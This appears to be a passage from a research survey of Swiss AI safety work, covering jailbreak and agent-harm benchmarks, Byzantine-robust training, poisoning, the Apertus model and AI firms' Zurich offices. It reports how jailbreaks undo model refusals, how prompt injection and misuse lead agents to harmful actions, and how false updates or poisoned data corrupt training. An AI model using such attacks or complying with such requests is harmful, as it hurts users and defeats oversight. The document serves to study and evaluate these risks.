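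Deciding whether a jailbreak has worked is harder than checking a picture's label. The team compared six automated judges on 300 examples, using the majority view of three experts as the correct label for the jailbreak attempts. A judge that looked for set phrases agreed with the labels only 56% of the time, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B both agreed about 90% of the time. The team chose Llama because its weights are public, whereas OpenAI could change or withdraw GPT-4, and later scores would then not be comparable with earlier ones.

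The 2024 results are out of date, since newer models have replaced all four that the team tested. An attack from EPFL succeeded on 78% of the requests to GPT-4, while an older automated attack succeeded on only 4%. The same model could therefore look safe or unsafe depending on the attack, and Nasr and colleagues later found the same with defences. The requests and the judge stay useful longer than the scores. Chao and colleagues report that other researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, adopted parts of the benchmark within two months of its release.

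### From harmful answers to harmful actions

A jailbroken chatbot only produces text, but a jailbroken agent can also send emails or move money. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tested whether agents carry out openly malicious requests from their own users, whereas in AgentDojo the user is innocent and the attack comes from outside. EPFL deserves only part of the credit for AgentHarm, because most of the team worked at the security company Gray Swan AI or the UK AI Security Institute, and Maksym Andriushchenko listed EPFL as an additional affiliation.

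AgentHarm has 110 basic tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, harassment and terrorism. Variants with vaguer wording or added hints bring the total to 440. In one task, the user asks the agent to find a forger and order a fake passport by email. All the tools are harmless imitations. Code checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address, and gives partial credit. A language model answers only narrow questions, such as whether the agent asked for a passport in the email. Counting refusals alone would miss cases in which a jailbreak stops a model from refusing but also leaves it unable to complete the task.

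That confusion was rare in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85% of the direct requests but only 17% once the team added a general-purpose jailbreak. It scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it then accepted, almost the same as on harmless versions. Mistral Large 2 refused about 1% of the requests even without a jailbreak.

Newer models still differ widely in how often they refuse requests. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B refused 95.5% of requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 84.1%, while the other five models refused fewer than 7%. Two very large models, with 405 and 550 billion parameters, refused none, so size alone does not make a model refuse. These figures are not comparable with those from 2024 because the paper used a smaller set of 208 scenarios and, with limited access to some models, tested them in two different ways. The paper also describes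 the set as 44 behaviours in four versions each, which would make 176 scenarios, not 208.

OS-Harm, which Thomas Kuntz and colleagues published in 2025 with Flammarion and Andriushchenko among the authors, covers agents that operate a whole computer through its screen. It has 150 tasks, divided equally between deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and harmful mistakes that nobody asked for. A language model judges each run, and the team checked its verdicts against human labels. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) repeated this check and got the same overall result:

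| Type of task | Runs | Unsafe according to humans | Unsafe runs the judge caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | 50 | 41 | 26 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 50 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Unprompted mistakes | 50 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

The agent did harm in most of the misuse tasks and occasionally when nobody wanted it to. The judge missed 22 of the 61 unsafe runs, so relying on it alone would have made the agent seem considerably safer than it was.

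Later tests focus on harm that follows from innocent requests. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) takes its definition of harm from OS-Harm but uses only harmless instructions, such as a request to forward a document that happens to contain passwords. In *SEAM* (2026), an agent must combine two facts, each harmless by itself, to notice a danger such as an allergy or a clash between medicines. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) turns ordinary computer tasks into hazardous ones to train agents to act safely.

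Companies' use of these tests is the best evidence that EPFL's work has had influence outside universities, but some of that evidence comes from the researchers themselves. Maksym Andriushchenko writes in his Foresight Institute profile that DeepMind, Meta, xAI and "Anthropic / UK AI Safety Institute" have used benchmarks he co-authored. Using a benchmark is also a modest form of influence, since a company can report its score without delaying a release or changing a model in response.

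### Training with dishonest participants

Guerraoui's group studies attacks on the training process. When many computers train a model together, each uses its own data to calculate how the model's parameters should change. A central server averages these updates, applies the result and starts the next round. Computer scientists call a participant "Byzantine" if it may behave in any way, whether through a fault or malice.

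Suppose five participants send the updates 1, 1.1, 0.9, 1 and 100. The four honest updates average 1, but the mean of all five is 20.8. If the dishonest participant sent −9 instead, the mean would be −1, which would push the model in the wrong direction. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a weighted sum of updates can't tolerate even one Byzantine participant, whatever the weights, as long as none of them is zero.

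The median of the five updates is 1, so the false value does no damage. But a real update is a list of millions or billions of numbers, and taking the median of each one separately can produce a combination that nobody sent. Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which picks one of the updates actually sent. In a slightly adapted version, it works like this when at most one of the five participants is dishonest:

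1. For each update, the server measures the distance to the other four and ignores the largest.
2. It squares the remaining three distances and adds them up. Each update of 1 gets a score of 0.02, while 1.1 and 0.9 get 0.06 each. The score for 100 is over 29,000.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score, which here is 1.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023), a later paper from Guerraoui's group, gives a bound on the error of this version of Krum. With n participants, of whom at most f are dishonest, the squared distance between Krum's choice and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates, where κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)). In the example, κ is 8 and the honest variance is 0.005, so the squared distance is at most 0.04 and Krum's choice lies between 0.8 and 1.2, whatever the fifth participant sends.

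The guarantee requires that the server be honest and that fewer than half of the participants be dishonest. The original rule tolerated slightly fewer dishonest participants, according to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022). For the guarantee to be useful, the honest participants must also broadly agree. If their updates were −3, 1, 1 and 5, the average would still be 1, but the variance would be 8 and the guarantee would allow any result between −7 and 9. *Fall of Empires* (2019) showed that attackers can exploit such disagreement by sending false updates that look normal, and can reverse the direction of training under both Krum and the median.

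These rules suit projects in which hospitals or phone users keep their data and send only updates. A company that trains a model in its own data centre controls all the machines, so it has less reason to expect false updates, but it still has to worry about false data. The group's most ambitious claim builds on a proof that, for some simple models, a participant can do any damage by poisoning its data that it could do by sending false updates.

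### The argument that large models can't be secure

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that a large model can't combine high accuracy with strong security guarantees. Five of the eight authors, including Guerraoui, were at EPFL. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, who had worked on Krum at EPFL, was by then at the École Polytechnique near Paris. The argument starts from the claim that the best models must memorise huge amounts of text, most of which comes from unvetted internet users with widely differing views. Training averages the influence of all this text, so the authors argue that securing it can't be easier than securing an ordinary average.

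When some people lie, no method can always recover even the average of the honest reports. Suppose four people report −1 and one reports 1, and exactly one of the five is lying. If the liar reported 1, the honest average is −1. If the liar reported −1, it is −0.5. The reports are the same in both cases, so any method must give the same answer, which is off by at least 0.25 in at least one of them. The unavoidable error grows with the share of liars and with how much honest people may differ.

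The paper then applies this to a model with a trillion parameters when one user in a thousand is malicious, and finds a squared error of about a million. That is an error of about a thousand units, which is small compared with an honest update, which can be a million units long in the same calculation. A thousandth of the users can therefore shift the average by about a thousandth of that length. The harm depends on the direction of the shift, which the theorem doesn't specify.

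A similar argument applies to differential privacy, which requires that removing one person's data barely change the trained model. Known theorems imply that this requirement ruins accuracy in the worst case unless the people whose data is used far outnumber the model's parameters. A model with trillions of parameters has more parameters than there are people on Earth.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that training can be secure if most participants are honest and each supplies plenty of similar data. They think this is unrealistic for language models, because different users write such different things. They dismiss fine-tuning and hidden instructions as "alchemical fixes" that guarantee nothing. They call for a moratorium on rushed deployment and say developers should have to prove that a model complies with the law before selling it.

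Later experiments support part of the argument. Souly and colleagues tested a poisoning attack that worked with far less than a thousandth of the data. The AgentHarm results also support the warning about fine-tuning, since a single jailbreak undid most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals. Nobody has proved a large language model secure against every attack of this kind.

But the paper's conclusion that large models are "bound to be dangerous" goes further than its theorems, which rule out guarantees against the worst case. A system without such a guarantee can still be safe enough for many uses. The theorem on poisoning assumes that nobody can tell malicious contributors from honest ones, whereas developers can filter their sources and give trusted data more weight. The theorems also concern only the model, while a defence like ETH's CaMeL works outside it. Companies rejected the proposed moratorium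 and released larger models without waiting for proofs, but this is no evidence that the models are secure.

### Who has left and what continues

Andriushchenko completed his doctorate at EPFL in 2024 and joined the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, in September 2025. He leads a group on AI safety and alignment there, with a $1 million grant from the philanthropy Coefficient Giving, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026). Much future work on agent benchmarks may therefore take place in Germany. El-Mhamdi also continues his research elsewhere. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), which revisits a variant of Krum, cites a 2025 paper he co-wrote on turning false-update attacks into data poisoning.

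Flammarion remains in Lausanne, and Schmidt Sciences' *Nicolas Flammarion* lists him in its programme on trustworthy AI. His doctoral student Francesco D'Angelo studies how the parts of a language model work together when it picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. EPFL (2025) reports that Google will pay D'Angelo's salary for two years and provide a mentor. This research is closer to alignment than the benchmarks are, because it examines the causes of a model's behaviour. So far it uses artificial tasks, and it will take much more work to explain why a commercial model deceives someone or refuses a request.

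The EPFL AI Center coordinates AI research and teaching across the institute and connects it with companies and public bodies. Marcel Salathé, an epidemiologist, and Pascal Frossard, an electrical engineer, founded the center. *Pioneering AI, transforming futures* states the center's aim as "trustworthy, accessible, and inclusive AI", which is much broader than safety in the sense used here. The "over 100 professors" the center advertises work on AI of every kind, so the number is a poor measure of how many study safety.

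In February 2026 EPFL's Data Science Lab was advertising for a postdoctoral researcher to lead work on safe AI and alignment, according to jobup.ch's *Postdoc position on AI alignment and safe AI available at EPFL DLAB* (2026). The job also included work on Apertus, where a Swiss team can change how the model is trained as well as test the finished product.

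## What do Switzerland's public AI model and supercomputer do for safety?

Apertus is a large language model that ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) built with public money and released in September 2025. They published the weights, the training code and the scripts for rebuilding the training data, so outsiders can examine every stage of the model's development and do some kinds of safety research that the big companies' models don't allow. Apertus is no better than many comparable models at refusing harmful requests, and it is much less capable than the best models. Its backers mostly defend the spending as a way to depend less on foreign suppliers.

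### The institute, the money and the machine

ETH and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023 to develop large open models, and later founded the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI) to run it. Researchers from more than ten Swiss academic institutions take part. The ETH Board, which supervises both universities, is giving the initiative CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The universities and outside funders also contribute. EPFL's *Advancing AI* lists Swisscom, the private bank Julius Baer, the watchmaker Audemars Piguet and Google among the industry partners.

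The computing time may well be worth more than the cash. The initiative started with 10 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour) on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer in Lugano. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, so the initial allocation equals about 39 days of the whole machine. When Alps came online, CSCS claimed it ranked at least sixth in the world, according to ITPro's *Swiss supercomputer Alps comes online, aimed at complex AI development*.

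Research teams get time on Alps through grants from CSCS, as the Apertus team did. Since July 2026 CSCS has also offered its users, and through them Swiss academics generally, a service that runs Apertus. Anyone else can download the model or chat with it on a website described in Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The ETH Board wants the initiative's models to be "trustworthy" and names health care, sustainability, science, education, robotics and augmented reality as fields for their use, but it does not list AI safety research.

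### What went into the model

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained both on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages, according to the project's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). About 40% of the text is in languages other than English.

The Apertus team was unusually careful about consent. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to state which automated programs may copy their pages. Developers who respect these files at all usually apply the version in force when a program copied the page. The Apertus team instead checked the January 2025 files of the million English and million non-English websites that supply the most text. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, the team deleted its text from the whole collection, back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English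 text and 4% of the rest. The team kept text from sites whose files it couldn't retrieve.

In nine languages, the team also removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic. It replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders but left people's names in. Staab and colleagues at ETH had already found that models can infer a good deal about a writer from text without any such identifiers.

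The amount of computation matters because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For the larger model this gives:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

Hernández-Cano and colleagues calculate 6.74 × 10^24 with a more detailed method. Either way, Apertus is at about two-thirds of the threshold. A model of the same size would cross it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. The main training run took around 6 million GPU hours, so at the same efficiency 9 million would be enough to cross the threshold. Switzerland therefore already has the hardware to train a model that EU law would presume to pose a systemic risk.

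### How the training limits memorisation

A model that repeats its training text word for word can leak private information and infringe copyright. To prevent this, the team used a method called the Goldfish loss. A loss is the number that training is designed to minimize.

1. In ordinary training, the model reads a passage and estimates at each point how likely every possible next token is. The loss is lower the more probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.
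2. The Goldfish loss skips about one token in 50. The model still reads the skipped token, but gets no credit for predicting it.
3. A fixed formula picks the tokens to skip by looking at the 50 tokens before each one. If the same passage turns up again, the formula skips the same tokens, so the model can't fill the gaps through repetition.
4. When someone later prompts the model with the start of the passage, it has to guess at every gap. A wrong guess tends to send the rest of the text in a different direction.

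The loss is −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), where xᵢ is the token at position i, Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped. A 500-token passage has about ten skipped tokens. If the model had a 70% chance of guessing each one correctly, it would reproduce the whole passage in about 3% of attempts (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028).

To test the method, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, in the training data between one and 128 times each. It then gave the model the start of each passage and compared the continuation with the original. The larger model had memorised almost none of the planted text. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.180 on passages it had seen 128 times and 0.175 on passages it had never seen.

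The exceptions were 22 of the 10,672 planted passages, which scored 0.7 or more and all came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web holds many copies of these works with slightly different line breaks. The formula uses the preceding 50 tokens to choose which tokens to skip, so a moved line break changes which ones it skips, and the model learns from one copy what it missed in another. A leaked document reposted in several formats would presumably be at risk of memorization in the same way.

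### A charter for controversial questions

After this first stage, developers train a model further to prefer some answers over others. For most topics, the Apertus team used an existing scoring model based on Meta's Llama. For moral, political and cultural controversies, the team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, which draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus-building. Most articles cover matters like accuracy, courtesy and privacy. Article 10, which is about alignment in the strict sense, requires that humans keep ultimate control and rules out the AI having separate interests, "including any form of self-preservation or power-seeking".

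Apertus drafts ten answers to a question, and Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses the charter to rate each one from 1 to 9. Qwen3-32B then compares the five best in pairs. Further training makes Apertus more likely to give the kind of answer that ranked high among its drafts.

The team also asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article, and reports average agreement of 97.3%, or 90.8% when people who were neutral or unsure are included. Few people would object to "preventing harm", so the survey is better evidence that the charter is inoffensive than that it captures specifically Swiss values.

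It is also unclear how much Article 10 achieves. The team used the charter to score answers on controversial topics, but an AI agent would more likely have a chance to gain power during an ordinary task, such as managing someone's accounts. The safety benchmarks the team ran measure bias, toxic language and compliance with harmful requests, but not power-seeking.

### How Apertus did in safety tests

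The most informative of these benchmarks is HarmBench, a set of harmful requests ranging from harassment to biological weapons. The table shows how often these requests succeeded, first when made directly and then with human-written jailbreaks. Lower figures are safer. "Fully open" models come with their training data and code, while developers of "open-weight" models publish little more than the finished weights.

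| Model | Type | Direct requests | Human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Fully open | 10.3% | 36.2% |
| Apertus 8B | Fully open | 16.2% | 39.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Fully open | 9.7% | 25.1% |
| EuroLLM 22B | Fully open | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 24.7% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Open-weight | 13.1% | 10.1% |

The larger Apertus model refuses direct harmful requests about as well as its fully open peers and better than Llama, but simple jailbreaks work on it more than a third of the time. Hernández-Cano and colleagues deliberately did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks, because anyone with the weights can train that resistance away. They leave this protection to whoever deploys the model, so a newspaper or canton that runs Apertus for the public has to add its own filters. The ETH research on broken defences suggests that these filters will stop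 only unsophisticated attackers.

Safety training in English often carries over poorly to other languages, so the team also ran a test in 12 languages. For requests about crime, the larger model's harm score was 39 in English, 41 in Bengali and 44 in Korean, a fairly small spread. But the team trained Apertus to converse in 149 languages, so most remain untested.

Team members also tested the model by hand with risky requests, including some about chemical and biological weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in rarely spoken languages. The developers, who were judging their own model, found room for improvement but no reason to delay the release. In a separate report, *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, Ibrahim (2025) found that Apertus reproduces the biases of large commercial systems.

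### Use and performance since the release

CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. This version can process images and audio, and is better at reasoning and using tools. The announcement included no safety results, although tool use exposes a model to the prompt injection attacks that ETH researchers study. The team had released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models, a month earlier, and plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027.

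People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by its first anniversary, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Downloads are a weak measure of use, however, and the project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of only about 70 outside deployments. The best-documented one is in the canton of Ticino, where the local company Artificialy adapted the smaller model to translate administrative documents without sending them to a commercial provider. The Basel news site Bajour uses Apertus to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Abroad, AI Singapore adapted it for Southeast Asian languages, and the organisation Current AI chose it as the basis for a chatbot, according to Petersen's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*.

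The Zurich digital agency Liip tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions but has not used it in any client project. Liip found version 1.5 more useful than the first release but still too likely to make statements that the sources don't support.

Apertus is best at multilingual tasks. At its release, the larger model scored highest among the models the team compared on XCOPA, a multilingual test of common-sense reasoning. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 65.2%, while OLMo 2, a fully open American model with less than half as many parameters, scored 71.9%. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* still advertises Apertus as "competitive with top open models" of its size. That is true for translation, but Swissinfo reports that the original 70-billion-parameter model is well behind similar open-weight models in programming, mathematics and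 reasoning. Even Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company that earns money from Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release.

### What researchers can learn from an open model

The best safety argument for Apertus is that researchers can trace its behaviour back to its training. The team published intermediate versions of the model as well as the final one, so a researcher who finds a bias or a dangerous ability can look for when it appeared and what text the model was being trained on at the time. Companies that sell access to a finished model, or release only its weights, don't make this possible.

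The team also planted a small amount of artificial poisoned data in the training text and published it for research. Florian Tramèr advised the project, and its contributors included Javier Rando, who worked on the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues. The larger Apertus model has more than five times as many parameters as the largest model in that study, so researchers can check whether the findings hold at that size in a model whose training data they know. Few academic groups could afford to train a model that large for this purpose.

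However, Apertus may not have the problems that matter most. Safety researchers worry about models that recognise when someone is testing them, or that pursue a goal through many steps without supervision. Apertus is weak at multi-step tasks, so it is poorly suited to studying either problem. It is more useful for studying memorisation, data poisoning and the origins of bias.

### Weights that nobody can recall

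Openness also makes dangerous abilities harder to contain. A company that discovers one in its chatbot can switch the chatbot off, but the Apertus team can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* (Ibrahim, 2026) focuses on cybersecurity, where open models can help both defenders and criminals.

For now the added danger is probably small, since a criminal can download more capable open models from China. But this is only true while Apertus lags behind those models, and its developers want to catch up. Hernández-Cano and colleagues filter the data before training starts, partly because safety training is easy to undo. Their filters cover opt-outs, personal data and toxic language, but not instructions for hacking or making weapons. If Apertus 2.0 or a later version gets close to the frontier, filtering for dangerous knowledge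 would be the obvious next step.

### Does the money buy safety or independence?

The developers put independence first. Imanol Schlag, who leads the project with Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL, says Apertus is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models. CSCS describes the long-term goal as a "sovereign AI infrastructure", meaning one that Switzerland controls. Switzerland will also have its own model to present at the 2027 summit.

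This case grew stronger on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). Any foreign hospital or ministry that relied on one of those models would have had to find a replacement at once, whereas nobody can withdraw Apertus from the canton of Ticino.

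But Apertus could have replaced those models only for undemanding work, such as translating documents. It also depends on foreign technology. Alps runs on American chips, Google is a member of the institute, and the team used Chinese and American models to judge Apertus's answers. These dependencies are less risky than a subscription, because the chips are already in Lugano and the judging models are free to download. The difficulty would come when Alps needs new chips. Ibrahim (2025) reports in *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty* that many people still consider true independence in AI out of reach, despite the millions Switzerland has invested.

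Critics say the money is more for sovereignty than for safety, and they are largely right about its purpose. Apertus uses a significant share of the public computing time available for AI, and Lavrovsky acknowledges to Swissinfo that this allocation is disputed. Time spent making the model more competitive cannot be used for, say, a large study of how to detect deception in existing open models, which would not require a Swiss model.

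The indirect benefits may matter more. The ETH Board cites estimates that only a few hundred people in the world know how to develop the largest models, and it wants SNAI to train more of them. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), similarly argues that scientists need to work on this technology directly. Officials who have to assess a foreign developer's safety claims would be better off with advisers who have trained a large model themselves, but no Swiss authority is yet responsible for assessing such claims.

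### Sharing the computer with poorer countries

Switzerland also uses Alps for diplomacy, through the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN). The Swiss foreign ministry launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024 with ETH, EPFL, CSCS, the European research network ELLIS, the Finnish computing centre CSC and the non-profit Data Science Africa. ICAIN gives researchers, mainly from poorer countries, time on supercomputers and help from engineers. Besides Alps, its founders offered LUMI, a European machine in Finland.

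CSC's *ICAIN* said the network would be fully operational by early 2025. A year after that date, Russo (2026) listed five pilot projects and described only one research result, from a project on African weather forecasts. Ciira wa Maina's team at Dedan Kimathi University of Technology in Kenya ran GraphCast, a forecasting model from Google DeepMind, on Alps and compared its forecasts with measurements from more than 100 African weather stations. The temperature and rainfall errors were about twice those typical for Europe. The team now hopes to retrain the model on regional data, which will again require a supercomputer.

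This finding is useful, and Maina's students learned to work with a kind of machine they had never had access to. But it is a modest result for two years, and it concerns fairness between regions more than AI safety. In the pilot closest to safety, ETH, EPFL and the International Committee of the Red Cross are developing language models for humanitarian work. These models would handle sensitive information from war zones, where a leak could put people in danger. Switzerland is also looking for more partners. It discussed cooperation on public AI infrastructure with India at a meeting in Bengaluru in December 2026, according to IANS's *India, Switzerland look at closer ties on AI infrastructure* (2026).

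## How do AI companies' Zurich offices affect local safety research?

The graduates who learn to build large models at ETH and EPFL are the people American AI companies most want to hire. Six of those companies have offices in Zurich, and most of the research they have described doing there makes models more capable. Some pay for doctoral students at the universities and write papers with them. The companies also offer salaries that no university can match, and the head of the ETH AI Center sees many of its graduates leave for large technology companies. Nobody has published figures on how many of these graduates worked on safety, or on where they would have gone without the Zurich offices.

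### Who has research staff in Zurich

The six are Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026), a trade magazine's summary of reporting by the newspaper NZZ. The companies rarely publish headcounts for a single office, so what is known about each is uneven:

- Google has been in Zurich for two decades, as Telegrafi's *OpenAI expands presence in Europe* notes, and employs several thousand people there in all kinds of jobs. Its AI researchers include Geirhos, who works at Google DeepMind on video models such as Veo 3.
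- Apple hired Google AI experts for a secretive Zurich laboratory, according to a Financial Times report from 2024 that Greater Zurich Area, the region's marketing agency, cites.
- OpenAI announced its office in December 2024, with three researchers from Google DeepMind.
- Microsoft opened an AI office in February 2025, also with three people from Google DeepMind. Two of them had built Google's tool for generating podcasts, Fortune (2025) reported.
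- Anthropic announced the same month that Neil Houlsby, another Google DeepMind researcher, would lead its new office, according to Euronews (2025).
- Meta had researchers in Zurich working on reasoning by March 2025, and hired OpenAI's three founders there that June.

Anthropic's office is the best documented. Netzwoche's *Anthropic mietet Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2025, updated November 2026) reports that about 20 people say on LinkedIn that they develop AI for the company in Zurich, and that roughly half of them joined within the past six months. Anthropic has also leased about 2,500 square metres in a former post office by the river Limmat, which should be ready in the first half of 2027. Property experts estimate that the space would fit 150 desks. Benn (2026), in *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich*, presents this as a plan to create 150 jobs,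 but Anthropic would not comment on its plans. Even with every desk filled, the Zurich office would have fewer staff than Anthropic's London office, where about 200 people worked in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office* (2026).

### Mostly capability research

OpenAI said its Zurich unit would start with multimodal research, on systems that combine text, images and sound. The Decoder reported that the company called this work essential for its goal of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI did not give safety as the purpose, though better multimodal models may also be safer in some respects.

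Anthropic has described its office in two ways. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in a Greater Zurich Area announcement that Houlsby's team would focus on "core technical challenges in safe, and responsible ML and AI". Anthropic's job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training*, describes a Zurich team that helps develop the next generation of language models and works mainly on multimodal capabilities. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Anthropic (2026) was still advertising the job in July.

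Both descriptions could be accurate, since the advertisement covers only one team and Anthropic says it wants to make the models it builds safe. The advertisement is probably the better guide to what most of the staff do, because it has to attract people with the right skills and an office of 20 people is too small to have many teams.

Companies seem to put more of their European safety work in London. Bowden (2026) reports in *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London* that OpenAI decided in February 2026 to make London its largest research hub outside the United States, starting from a team of 30. The London group will be responsible for key work on safety, reliability and performance evaluation, according to Particle.news' summary, *OpenAI Elevates London to Its Biggest Research Hub Outside the U.S*. An ETH graduate who wants to do safety research at OpenAI may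 therefore have to leave Switzerland, despite the company's Zurich office.

### Three researchers who changed employers twice

Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai worked together at Google DeepMind in Zurich. They helped develop the Vision Transformer, which uses the architecture behind language models to analyse images. In December 2024 OpenAI hired all three, and heise online's *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland* reported the hires along with the new branch. Beyer writes on his homepage that the three co-founded the office.

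In June 2025 all three left for Meta, which was recruiting for its "superintelligence" project, according to Reuters' *Meta hires three OpenAI researchers, WSJ reports* (2025). OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers* notes that OpenAI confirmed their departure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier spoken of $100 million signing bonuses at Meta. The Decoder reported that Beyer denied receiving one and said he would stay in Zurich.

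All three founders of OpenAI's Zurich office left for Meta after about half a year. Netzwoche still listed the office in October 2026, so it survived their departure. But a professor who had planned a joint project with them would have had to renegotiate it with Meta or find someone else at OpenAI. A new office can depend on so few people that its ties to a university are ties between individuals, which may outlast their jobs.

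The other new offices hired from the same small group. Houlsby and Matthias Minderer, one of Microsoft's three recruits, had written the original Vision Transformer paper with Beyer, Kolesnikov, Zhai and others. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO headhunted 3 former colleagues from Google DeepMind* reports that Minderer and the other two recruits announced that they were founding members of Microsoft's office. At first, then, the new offices competed mainly with Google for experienced staff and much less with the universities. They will probably compete more with the universities as they grow, because few people in Zurich have Houlsby's experience and the universities produce new graduates every year.

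### What the universities gain

Funding is the easiest benefit to document. Google gave the ETH AI Center CHF 500,000 in 2026 and has provided three ETH doctoral researchers with funding and mentors, according to Netzwoche. At EPFL, Google supports Francesco D'Angelo and helped fund Maksym Andriushchenko's doctorate, according to Andriushchenko's page at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. Google could pay for fellowships from California. A nearby office matters more for mentoring, because students can meet their mentors every week.

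Internships and joint papers have produced safety research. Javier Rando was a doctoral student of Florian Tramèr and Mrinmaya Sachan at ETH, with a fellowship from the ETH AI Center, and named the oversight of superintelligent systems among his interests. On a later version of his homepage, he marks two papers with Tramèr as "Work done at Meta", one about poisoned training data and the other about images that jailbreak a model. He then joined Anthropic, where he worked on the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues. Tramèr's group has also written papers with staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

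These papers show that ETH and the companies work together on safety, but they don't show that the Zurich offices made this possible, because papers usually list an author's employer and not their office. Security researchers also collaborate easily at a distance, as the AgentHarm team did.

Offices can also keep people in Switzerland. Greater Zurich Area's *Anthropic in Greater Zurich* quotes Houlsby as saying that one can meet AI researchers "over a beer" near ETH. A better example is a researcher whose first Zurich position, according to their *Curriculum Vitae*, was a postdoc at the ETH AI Center under Andreas Krause and two other supervisors, starting in October 2024. The researcher joined Meta in Zurich in March 2025 to work on reasoning and self-improving agents, then moved to another company, Project Prometheus, in January 2026. Throughout, the researcher has kept a guest position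 at ETH and supervised students there, which would have been much harder if the Meta job had been in California. However, the students work on discovery with generative models and reinforcement learning, which is not safety research.

Computing power is a more speculative benefit. The companies have far more of it than any university, and an intern can presumably use some for a summer. But the best-documented computing support for Swiss projects came from outside the companies. Schmidt Sciences paid for the CaMeL team's computing, and the Apertus team used the Alps supercomputer.

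Companies also send prominent visitors. ETH Zurich's *Global Lecture Series* (2026) announces a public conversation on 10 December 2026 between Kaplan and the ETH professor Ana Klimovic about the future of advanced models. Students can hear from someone who helps run a frontier company, but one event is weak evidence of research cooperation.

### What the universities may lose

In spring 2026 Anthropic advertised jobs for AI engineers and researchers in Zurich at CHF 280,000 to 680,000 a year. That is about two and a half to six times the average salary of an AI engineer in Switzerland, which is about CHF 113,600 according to job portal figures that Benn cites. Google's gift to the ETH AI Center is less than one year's salary at the top of Anthropic's range. Anthropic's current advertisements don't list salaries, so the range may have changed.

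Krause, who heads the centre, told the NZZ that a large share of its graduates move to big technology companies. But the centre covers AI in general, so his remark includes people who work in medicine or robotics as well as those in safety. It also includes graduates who move to the United States rather than join the Zurich offices. The NZZ found that no exact figures exist.

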